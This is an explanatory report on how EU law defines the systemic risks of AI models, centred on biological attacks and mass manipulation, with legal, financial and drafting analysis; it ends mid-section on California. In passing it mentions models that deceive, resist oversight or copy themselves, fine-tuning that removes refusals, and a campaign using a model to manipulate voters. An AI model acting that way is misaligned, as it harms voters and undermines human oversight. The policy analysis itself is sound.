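# Systemic risks cited to justify regulating AI models: biological threats and manipulation

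## Background: AI models, their makers and the rules on them

Large AI models learn from huge collections of text, images and other data, and people use them to write, answer questions, program computers and carry out longer pieces of work. Governments have started to regulate the most capable models, and they justify the rules by citing harms that could reach very many people at once. One is a biological attack by someone who lacks the training to start an outbreak but gets from a model the guidance a skilled biologist could have given. Another is manipulation, in which a model shifts what large numbers of people believe or do, for example by favoring the same side in millions of private conversations before an election.

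Both harms appear in the reasoning behind the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. EU legislators give their reasons in numbered recitals before the binding articles. The *Recital 110* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as disinformation that threatens democratic values. The recital ties the size of a risk to a model's capabilities and reach. Biological risk depends mostly on capability, since one competent user might be enough, while manipulating whole populations also requires reach. The Act calls harms on this scale systemic risks, which roughly means large-scale risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

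### Models and systems

Training produces a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine those numbers with an input to get an output. During the main stage of training a language model, a computer predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of pieces, the parameters hold much of what the text contained, including biology.

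An AI system is a model plus the parts that make it usable. *Recital 97*, a page in the online copy of the Act published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives a user interface as the example of such a part. Others are filters, a search tool, or standing instructions from the company that runs the service. ChatGPT is a system that contains GPT models. The Act's rules on models cover general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products.

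The boundary between an AI model and the system around it is less clear than it should be for legal purposes. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and collected definitions from regulators, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model, and the latter often defined a model only by its relation to a system. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and treating the interface and any other added components as part of the system.

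Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the system built on it. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn out the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that its maker, the American company OpenAI, had collected to train GPT-3.5. The authority lifted the ban once OpenAI added disclosures. These changed the system, but as Sun and colleagues point out, the personal data may have remained in the model.

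The EU's voluntary code for model makers has the same difficulty. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's part on systemic risk, applies to models and not to systems. Yet companies that sign it accept that they should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it, because both affect what the model does.

### Providers and deployers

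Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a laboratory trains a model, a start-up builds a homework tutor on it, and a school gives the tutor to its pupils, then the laboratory is the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the tutor, and the school is the deployer. A parent who tries the tutor at home is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the use is personal.

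The duties on models apply only to the model's provider. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission gives the example of an employer who buys staff licences for a model already on sale. The employer is not the provider and need not check whether the model complies. A start-up that makes an AI system may have duties of its own, but only as the maker of that system.

The legal pressure on dangerous capabilities therefore falls on very few companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties on systemic risk. That makes supervision manageable, but it also means the duties don't directly bind the people who would misuse a model and affect them only through what providers decide to build, release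 or block.

### Closed and open-weight models

How much misuse a provider can block depends on how it releases the model. With a closed model, the provider keeps the parameters on its own servers and processes customers' requests there, so it can watch for abuse, add filters quickly, shut accounts or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. The provider can't see the requests made to those copies or take the copies back. Users can also train the model further, which can weaken its refusals. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists the release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk.

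Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it directly and small companies adapt it without asking permission. The Act exempts some open-source models from the duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities, to supply documentation to companies that build on the model, and to appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission gives research, innovation and transparency as the grounds for the exemption. To qualify, a model must have public weights, architecture and usage information, and a licence that allows anyone to use, change and pass it on. The provider must not charge for it. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the model's training data.

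The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of a frontier model has the same testing and risk-reduction duties as one that keeps them secret. It may not be able to fulfil those duties a year after release. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) lists the power to request a model's recall from the market, but a recall would end official downloads without removing existing copies.

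### Training compute

Regulators want to identify the most capable models early, preferably before their public release. To do this, the EU relies first on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

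A rule of thumb gives the total from two figures that a developer knows in advance. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so 2 operations. To work out how each parameter should change, it does about twice as much again, so 4 more. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

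Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The sum is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 12 with 24 zeros after it. (Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters. For those, the parameters in use per token are the ones to count.)

The rule agrees with an example in the Commission's guidelines, as reported in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* by PPC Land, a marketing news site. For a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the guidelines give 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and the rule gives 7.52 × 10²². Providers may also calculate compute from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast. In one example of this method, a model with 1 billion parameters used 370,000 hours of chip time, or 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This model has about a quarter of the parameters of the first but used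 nearly nine times the compute, so parameter count is a poor guide to training compute.

The European Commission asks providers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later rounds of training and the production of private synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety testing, experiments whose results the developer discards, and the compute that went into a larger parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a method called distillation. The last exclusion looks like a weakness, because a distilled model can gain much of its parent's ability with a fraction of the compute.

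Estimates may be off by 30%, so the true figure for the worked example could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range includes 10²⁵, the level above which the law presumes that a model is among the most capable.

Compute still has one large advantage, because a provider can estimate it before training ends, as the European Commission notes. The model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Compute also helps determine who is responsible for a modified model. A company that significantly modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission's rough criterion for a significant change is that it took more than a third of the original training compute, which is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the worked example. Few modifications come near that, so most people who adapt an open-weight model never take on a provider's duties.

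### Capability, propensity and safeguard

Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, which differs from what it usually does. The homework tutor's model, for example, might solve 98 out of 100 quadratic equations when plainly asked for solutions. This is a capability, meaning what a model can do at its best. The start-up wants pupils to learn, so it trains the model to offer hints and to decline when a pupil asks for the answer. This training is a safeguard, a measure that stops or limits an unwanted use of a capability. The model remains just as good at algebra as before. It might still give the answer away in 3 conversations out of 100. That rate is a propensity, meaning how often a model tends to behave in a certain way.

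Some propensities are unintended. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as fact. It notes that providers who follow the EU's code must consider propensities as well as capabilities.

Mixing up the three leads to bad inferences. If a model refuses a tester's dangerous request, the tester has learned that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have helped. The law also separates capability from safeguards. In the European Commission's reading, safeguards can bring a systemic risk down to an acceptable level, but they generally don't change a model's classification as one with systemic risk.

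A recent ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent relies on the same separation. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, leave providers free to develop the technical ability to generate images. A provider breaks the rule by marketing a system meant for such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so a person who downloads the weights gets its effects too, at least until somebody trains the model again. An output filter is a separate program in the system, so a person who downloads only the weights does not get it.

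### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out. Bans on certain practices, including some forms of manipulation, have applied since 2 February 2025. Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. All providers must respect copyright law and summarise their training data, and those whose models carry systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. To show that they meet these duties, providers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers, and the Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026.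 The amendments of July 2026 added the ban on sexual deepfakes, which took effect on 2 December 2026, and postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

Accounts differ on how much protection a provider gets from signing the Code. CSET described it as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a signatory complies. But under the European Commission's guidelines, only formal technical standards give that presumption, and the Code is a temporary way to demonstrate compliance until such standards exist. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and can expect more requests for information. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral voiced support.

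Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as one model. A product that a company launches under a new name in late 2026 may therefore legally count as an old model, with months left to comply. Outsiders can't always tell whether it does, because that may depend on training details the company hasn't published.

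## What "systemic risk" means in law

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties only on providers whose models carry systemic risk, so the definition of that term determines which providers have these duties. Legislators borrowed the term from banking, where it means something rather different, and this is the source of part of the dispute over the Act.

### Finance: failures that spread

In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) define systemic risk in banking as the risk that the whole system breaks down, as opposed to one of its parts. They found that economists used the term for three processes. Some meant a single large shock that hits most banks at once. Others meant a chain reaction in which bank A fails to repay bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), B then can't repay bank C, and so on. Still others meant a panic in which one bank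 fails and depositors pull their money out of all the others because they can't yet tell which ones made similar loans.

The chain reaction continues only if a bank loses more than its capital when a borrower fails. If A owes B €10 million and repays nothing, B survives with €12 million of capital and fails with €8 million. A bank with enough capital stops the chain, and the history of American banking suggests that most banks had enough. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest US bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had lent it money or held deposits with it. A federal insurer covered everyone's losses, but congressional staff worked out what would have happened otherwise. If creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, 27 banks would have lost more than their capital. If they had lost 10 cents, still more than twice the actual loss, no bank would have. Kaufman and Scott concluded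 that there was little if any evidence of one US bank's failure making solvent banks insolvent.

They were writing five years before the crisis of 2008. After it, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for such failures. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the board, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. In 2019 the Parliament and Council reworded the definition to expressly cover damage to the economy of a single member state. The recitals give three main signs that an institution matters to the whole system: its size, its links to others, and whether anyone else could provide its services if it failed. A fairly small institution can therefore be systemically important if many others depend on it.

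A definition of this kind also limits what governments may do. Taylor argues in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* that if a failing firm doesn't meet a clear definition of systemic risk, the government has no rationale for rescuing it. The AI Act uses the term as a basis for imposing duties rather than rescuing firms, but the same concern applies, because a vague definition leaves companies and regulators to argue about who has which duties.

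### Platforms: a list and a head count

Legislators next used the term in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), known as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. They listed systemic risks without defining the term, and used the number of users to decide which companies must address those risks. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is a tenth of its population.

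These companies must assess their risks at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, children, and physical and mental wellbeing. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* reports a strong consensus that disinformation is among the key systemic risks, though the categories are broad enough to cover a very wide range of other issues.

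The European Commission classed Amazon's online store as a very large platform in April 2023, and Amazon sued to annul the decision. It argued that marketplaces can't pose systemic risks because they aren't linked to one another as banks are, so trouble at one doesn't spread to the others. The General Court of the European Union (2025) dismissed the case. According to Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, the judges held that a risk is systemic if it could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and that a business with no links to others can pose one. Links between companies matter only if they add to the scale or impact of the harm. The judges also treated the user count as the sole test for classing a platform as very large, without separately assessing how dangerous the service is.

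A commentator at EU Law Analysis (2026) maintains that the Digital Services Act still works like financial supervision, since it requires companies to assess risks in advance and puts heavier duties on the most important companies, but accepts that the ruling limits the analogy. The ruling comes from the lower of the EU's two main courts and concerns platforms, so it doesn't settle what "systemic risk" means in the AI Act. But it makes it harder to argue that "systemic" in EU law must refer to failures that spread through a network.

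### The AI Act's definition

Unlike the rules for platforms, the AI Act defines "systemic risk", in Article 3(65). Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the definition. It has several conditions, each of which causes some difficulty.

First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced of these models have shown. The threshold therefore rises whenever someone releases a more advanced model.

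The word "specific" is harder to interpret. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) consider three readings. If a whole category of danger, such as help with cyberattacks, must exist only at the frontier, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can already help a little. If frontier models need only have the relevant ability, whether or not older ones have it too, nearly everything qualifies, even ordinary writing. They would prefer a more open law, but conclude that the best reading of this one is in between, requiring the level of risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. Two other passages in the Act suggest that this is a matter of degree. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities.

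Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing mass deaths with a two-year-old model and a 1 in 100 chance with the newest one. The newest model makes the attacker ten times as likely to succeed, so the risk is specific to it. If the old model also gave the attacker a 1 in 100 chance, the newest model would be just as dangerous, but the risk would no longer be specific to it and, on this reading, would no longer be systemic.

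The definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market. This can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model with few users can therefore meet this requirement through harm to public health alone, which matters for biological risk.

It is less clear what counts as an impact on a market. If legislators meant only commercial impact, a stolen election might count for less than a week of airport closures. They may have mentioned the market because the Act rests on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaties, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market. But Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act rests on the same article and has no such condition. They argue that the market includes the fundamental rights that EU law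 builds into it, and they would eventually delete the condition. Their reading seems right, since it would be odd for legislators to list fundamental rights and then ignore violations that cost nobody money.

Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning the businesses that build products on a model and sell them on. The Digital Services Act is about harm that spreads from user to user, while this condition is about harm that spreads from a model to the products that contain it. Manipulation fits this condition well, because if a model favors one political party, the tutoring apps, search tools and office assistants built on it may all do the same.

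A biological attack fits the value-chain condition badly. An epidemic spreads from person to person, and would spread just as fast if the attacker had used the model directly, with no other business involved. The dangerous capability does travel down the value chain, giving an attacker more products to search for it. Regulators more or less have to read the condition as covering the spread of the capability, because otherwise one of the main dangers legislators had in mind would fall outside their definition.

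### Biological attack and mass manipulation on the Code's checklist

Appendix 1.2 of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk, which repeat the conditions in this definition, and six contributing characteristics, which help providers recognise such a risk. It gives no method for scoring them, so the ratings below are a judgement about how each harm would probably unfold.

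| Characteristic | Biological attack with a model's help | Mass manipulation through a model |
|---|---|---|
| *Essential:* specific to high-impact capabilities | Yes, if the newest models help significantly more than older ones | Doubtful, if older or cheaper models persuade nearly as well |
| *Essential:* significant impact on the Union market | Yes, through harm to public health | Yes, unless only economic effects count |
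| *Essential:* impact can spread at scale across the value chain | Partly: the capability passes into products, but disease spreads outside them | Yes: products can inherit a model's slant |
| *Contributing:* grows with capability | Strong | Moderate |
| *Contributing:* grows with reach | Weak: one competent user might be enough | Strong |
| *Contributing:* can happen faster than people can respond | Strong once an outbreak starts, though preparation is slow | Mixed: opinions usually shift slowly, but a campaign can peak days before a vote |
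| *Contributing:* can set off other risks or chain reactions | Strong: hospitals, travel and trade | Moderate: distrust of elections and institutions |
| *Contributing:* hard or impossible to reverse | Strong: deaths are permanent | Moderate: people can change their minds again, but a country rarely reruns an election |
| *Contributing:* a few actors can cause disproportionate harm | Strong | Strong if one company or campaign can steer a widely used model |

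A biological attack fits the legal definition better overall, and the one criterion it fits awkwardly is mostly a drafting problem. Manipulation has a more serious weakness because it may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires. That depends on how much more persuasive the newest models are, which is an empirical question. The drafters avoided the problem for companies that sign the Code by naming both harms among the risks that every signatory must assess.

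The table doesn't include how likely the harm is, so a catastrophic attack that almost certainly won't happen could score high on every line. Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to settle doubtful cases by considering probability and severity, and to take precautions where the science is too thin for a full assessment. In practice, this leaves a lot to each provider's own estimate. The term has also moved far from its use in banking, where the chain reaction was central to one of its main meanings. In the table, it is one of six contributing characteristics.

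### Two hard cases

A small company could sell a cheap, mediocre language model that thousands of employers use to sort job applications. If the model marks down people with foreign-sounding names, those applicants face the same bias at one employer after another and can be shut out of much of the job market. The harm reaches very many people, violates a fundamental right, and spreads through every product that contains the model. But the model is nowhere near the frontier, and nothing suggests that its bias depends on an advanced capability, so the risk fails the condition of being specific to such capabilities.

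Hacker and colleagues believe that large-scale discrimination can meet the definition. The research they review on bias and model size is mixed. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, but hidden bias seems to grow with size in two major families, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT. They rely heavily on a different argument, that companies use advanced models in more places and people trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. That argument may well bring a biased frontier model within the definition, but it doesn't apply to the cheap model in this example, which has wide reach without advanced capability.

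False statements show the difficulty more clearly. In one comparison that Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 made things up 40% of the time and GPT-4, its more capable successor, 29%. They suggest that a better model's errors may be more convincing, which could offset their being rarer, but they admit that this is a narrow basis for calling the risk systemic. A definition limited to dangers specific to frontier models is likely to miss harms that older models cause more often.

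Other rules fill part of the gap. The AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses will apply to hiring from December 2027, and the Digital Services Act lists discrimination among the risks that very large platforms must assess. Neither puts the systemic-risk duties on the company that made the cheap model.

In the other case, a political campaign downloads an old open-weight model, runs it on rented computers, and uses it to hold private conversations with hundreds of thousands of voters. The campaign instructs the model to invent personal stories and play on each voter's fears. The company that published the model has no systemic-risk duties for it, because the model is far from the frontier.

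If the old model manipulates people about as well as the newest ones, manipulation isn't a systemic risk in the newest ones either, under the reading that Hacker and colleagues settle on. On that reading, a dangerous ability is less likely to count as a systemic risk the more widely it spreads. A company that signed the Code would still have to assess manipulation, since the Code names it, but one that didn't sign could argue from the text of the Act that it has no such risk to assess.

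The campaign is still subject to Article 5 of the Act, which bans the sale or use of AI systems of any capability that deliberately manipulate or deceive people into decisions likely to cause significant harm. The authorities may be able to punish the campaign if they find out about the private conversations and can prove the harm. But the systemic-risk rules don't require anyone to test the old model for this ability beforehand.

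### Does systemic risk lie in single models or between them?

Hacker and colleagues have a broader objection, which is that the AI Act looks for systemic risk in the capabilities of single models, while decades of research on finance have located it in the way the parts of a system interact. They propose four criteria in place of the Act's conditions:

- the scale and scope of the damage
- whether it includes collective harm, beyond the sum of the harms to individuals
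- whether it may be irreversible
- whether the system is complex, with connections that let failures cascade in ways nobody can fully predict

The paper also describes four levels at which such a failure can arise, and manipulation can illustrate all of them. The first is a single model, as when hundreds of products use one popular model with a political slant. The second is several models, as when competing companies train on similar data and their models end up with the same slant, so a user who switches assistants for a second opinion gets another answer slanted the same way. The third is the interaction between a model and a platform, as when a social network's recommendation software promotes model-written posts because they provoke reactions, which encourages people to generate more of them. The fourth is the interaction between a model and an institution, as when officials make decisions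 from slanted summaries they have no time to check. The paper's own example of a failure between model and platform is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent.

A provider that tests its own model before release has a fair chance of finding the slant in that model, but much less chance of finding slant in other systems. Samwald and colleagues list interactions with other AI systems, and the number of people who use a model, among the possible sources of risk that signatories should consider. But a company can't inspect its competitors' unreleased models, and it usually can't see how a social network ranks posts.

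When AI is built into a very large platform, authorities start from the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, according to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this sequence can work unless the assessment covers how the model and the platform affect each other.

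The appeal to finance is the weaker part of their case. A word can change its meaning when it moves to a new field, and the General Court has accepted that "systemic" did so for platforms. A biological attack doesn't fit the financial meaning well either. The chain reaction would run through hospitals, borders and supply chains, and AI models wouldn't need to interact to start it. Their practical point is stronger. When several models fail in the same way, each provider can truthfully report that its own model is no worse than the rest.

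The best reply is that duties should fall on a party that encounters new dangers first and can act on them. A frontier provider is usually the first to have a model with a new ability, and it can test the model, add safeguards or hold it back before anyone outside uses it. Nobody has similar control over how five companies' models interact with a social network.

Evidence from finance supports this reply. The recitals to the 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board cite an expert report which found that system-wide oversight is meaningless unless it somehow affects the supervision of individual firms. In the Continental Illinois figures, too, individual banks provided the protection by keeping enough capital and limiting how much they lent to any one borrower. A bank supervisor can prevent a systemic collapse by requiring each bank to take such precautions, and an AI regulator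 might do something similar with providers. The analogy holds best for biological risk, where a single model could be decisive. It is weaker for manipulation, since a careful provider can't compensate for what other companies' models and platforms do.

Hacker and colleagues accept much of this. They think legislators may legitimately limit the duties to models above some threshold to spare small companies, give everyone a clear line, or focus enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. But they object to including that threshold in the definition of systemic risk, which implies that less advanced models can't pose any.

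This drafting choice matters once the frontier moves. If a model released in 2026 could seriously help someone carry out a biological attack, it would help an attacker just as much in 2028, even if much better models existed by then. If the provider had published the weights, copies would still be in circulation. Yet under Article 3(64) the model's capabilities would no longer count as high-impact, because they would no longer match those of the most advanced models, so it could lose its classification. The Act's separate presumption uses a fixed training-compute threshold, which may keep such a model under the rules for longer. Still, the argument that new dangers appear first at the frontier justifies starting duties there, but not ending them when the frontier moves on. Legislators could avoid that by defining systemic risk broadly and setting out separately which providers have duties,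 and for how long.

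## Which risks regulators name, and which they leave out

The AI Act defines systemic risk so loosely that providers could dispute which dangers it covers, so the EU also names specific ones. Other governments have their own lists, and nearly all of these lists include biological weapons. European and Chinese texts also include manipulation, but American rules on AI models mostly omit it.

### The shared international list

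Several of these lists resemble the earlier Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that includes the United States, published it in October 2023. Its first action asks developers to find and reduce risks throughout a model's life. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) write that Recital 110 of the AI Act comes almost entirely from that action, and that this was intentional. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer.

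The European Commission's text of the recital lists assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control problems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes interference with critical infrastructure, bias and discrimination, disinformation, and privacy harms. The recital doesn't rank these risks or create duties by itself.

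It refers to disinformation rather than manipulation, and the two only partly overlap. A campaign that frightens each voter with carefully chosen true stories may be manipulating them without lying.

The other common reference is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and influence and manipulation. It sets no rules, but it shows that manipulation is an ordinary topic in international discussions of AI risk, so the absence of manipulation from American law needs some explanation.

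### How the EU's list shrank from six risks to four

Under the AI Act, the Code of Practice should identify the type and nature of systemic risks. The independent experts who drafted the Code began with six, which the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists as cyberattacks, CBRN risks, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

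The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cuts the core list to five risks by placing automated AI research under loss of human oversight. It keeps discrimination on the list only where it is large-scale, illegal and caused by a model's propensities, which excludes intentional misuse. It lists privacy, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent separately as "additional risks for consideration".

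The drafters also published the considerations behind their choice. Some came from the Act's definition and some concerned the nature of the harm, such as its speed and whether anyone could reverse it. Others were practical:

- whether major international frameworks recognise the risk
- whether providers can meaningfully assess it
- whether existing work shows that at least parts of it can be assessed

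Discrimination meets the practical criteria fairly well. The G7 code lists it as a risk, and a provider can test for it by giving a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The provider can't know how every employer will use the model, but it also can't know how every political campaign will use it.

In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters removed discrimination from the core list, leaving four compulsory risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They put discrimination in an appendix, among risks for "potential consideration", with privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment.

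Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that, under this change, providers would have to define risk tiers (levels of risk at which stronger safeguards are required) only for the four compulsory risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that outside assessors would have to examine only the risks the provider had selected, so nobody would be obliged to check whether the provider had left out an important one.

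### The drafters' reasons and their critics

The drafters' first reason was that other laws dealt with these risks better. CDT quotes them as citing the AI Act's rules on AI systems, EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies. CDT then examined what each law would require.

Suppose a start-up builds a hiring tool on a large model, and the tool marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. The tool is a high-risk system, so the start-up will have to manage its risks once the rules for such systems apply. But this duty covers only risks that the start-up can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. The start-up could hide the names from the model, but it couldn't retrain the model, which might still infer an applicant's background from schools, addresses or turns of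 phrase. If the model powers a product outside the high-risk categories, the duty doesn't apply.

The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so they cover a model's provider only if it also runs such a service. The Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection law is more relevant to privacy, though CDT notes that regulators still judge case by case whether a model contains personal data. CDT shows that these other laws leave gaps. Only the model's provider can do much about bias in the trained model itself, but it may not be the best party to fill every gap.

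The second reason was legal. The drafters read the Act as covering only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and ordinary discrimination doesn't require an advanced model. CDT objected that this adds a second test. A model must already be advanced enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules, and this reading also requires each risk to be linked to what makes the model advanced. CDT thought the scale at which people use such models should be enough without that link.

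The Act's lead negotiators objected too. In a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, they warned that providers who "adopt more extreme political positions" could distort European elections (Fortune, 2025). In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and other signatories relied on the negotiators' account of their intent and cited Article 51, which lets the Commission classify a model by its impact as well as its capabilities.

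The drafters have the better case on the wording. Article 51 determines which models the rules cover, while the definition of systemic risk is in Article 3(65), which includes the word "specific". The negotiators agreed to this text, though they may well have intended something broader.

The drafters applied their reading unevenly. Manipulation may fail the same test, yet it stayed on the list. This may be partly because the second draft tied manipulation to capabilities such as persuasion and autonomy, and discrimination to propensities, while the Act's definition mentions only capabilities. The distinction is not consistent, however, because the draft's description of loss of oversight also included a propensity, the tendency to deceive.

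A third reason was convenience. The civil society letter quotes the drafters' explanation that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of safety framework that many companies already had. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. If the drafters took their priorities from those frameworks, companies' earlier voluntary choices partly determined what the official code would require of them.

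Critics suspected political pressure. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the change. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a workshop participant argued for lighter requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation. This shows that the argument was being made, but not that it decided the draft.

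Harris and CDT's European office both signed the civil society letter, so their publications don't count as independent findings. Some critics had the opposite concern. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, worried in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that the Code defined risks outside any established scientific consensus.

### What the final Code requires

After meeting the AI Office's experts in March 2025, Benifei told Fortune that he saw "space for improvement". The final version of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from July 2025, shows he was partly right. It sets out two ways a risk can become one that a signatory must analyse.

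In the first route, the provider lists risks that its model could pose, drawing on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, public mental health and child sexual abuse material. It then analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

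Under the second route, four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4 go straight into the analysis without such a decision: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A provider that finds signs of racial bias in its new model has to consider discrimination as a risk, which the third draft would have let it skip more easily. But if it then finds that its older model was just as biased, it may conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stop assessing it. The provider has to keep assessing the risk of biological attacks, even if it expects its tests to show no danger.

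The final Code still distinguishes between systemic risks. Providers must analyse every risk they identify as systemic, but only four risks are certain to be identified that way. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, welcomed the Code because, they say, it no longer made such distinctions. Yet they also want the AI Office to add discrimination to the list in the appendix at the next review, due by 2027 at the latest, which would make little sense if the list no longer mattered.

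Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a "compromise" and a first level of protection. The drafters still held to their reading of the Act. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, their chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

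### California and New York

American states chose a narrower concept than systemic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), the law on transparency in frontier AI, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

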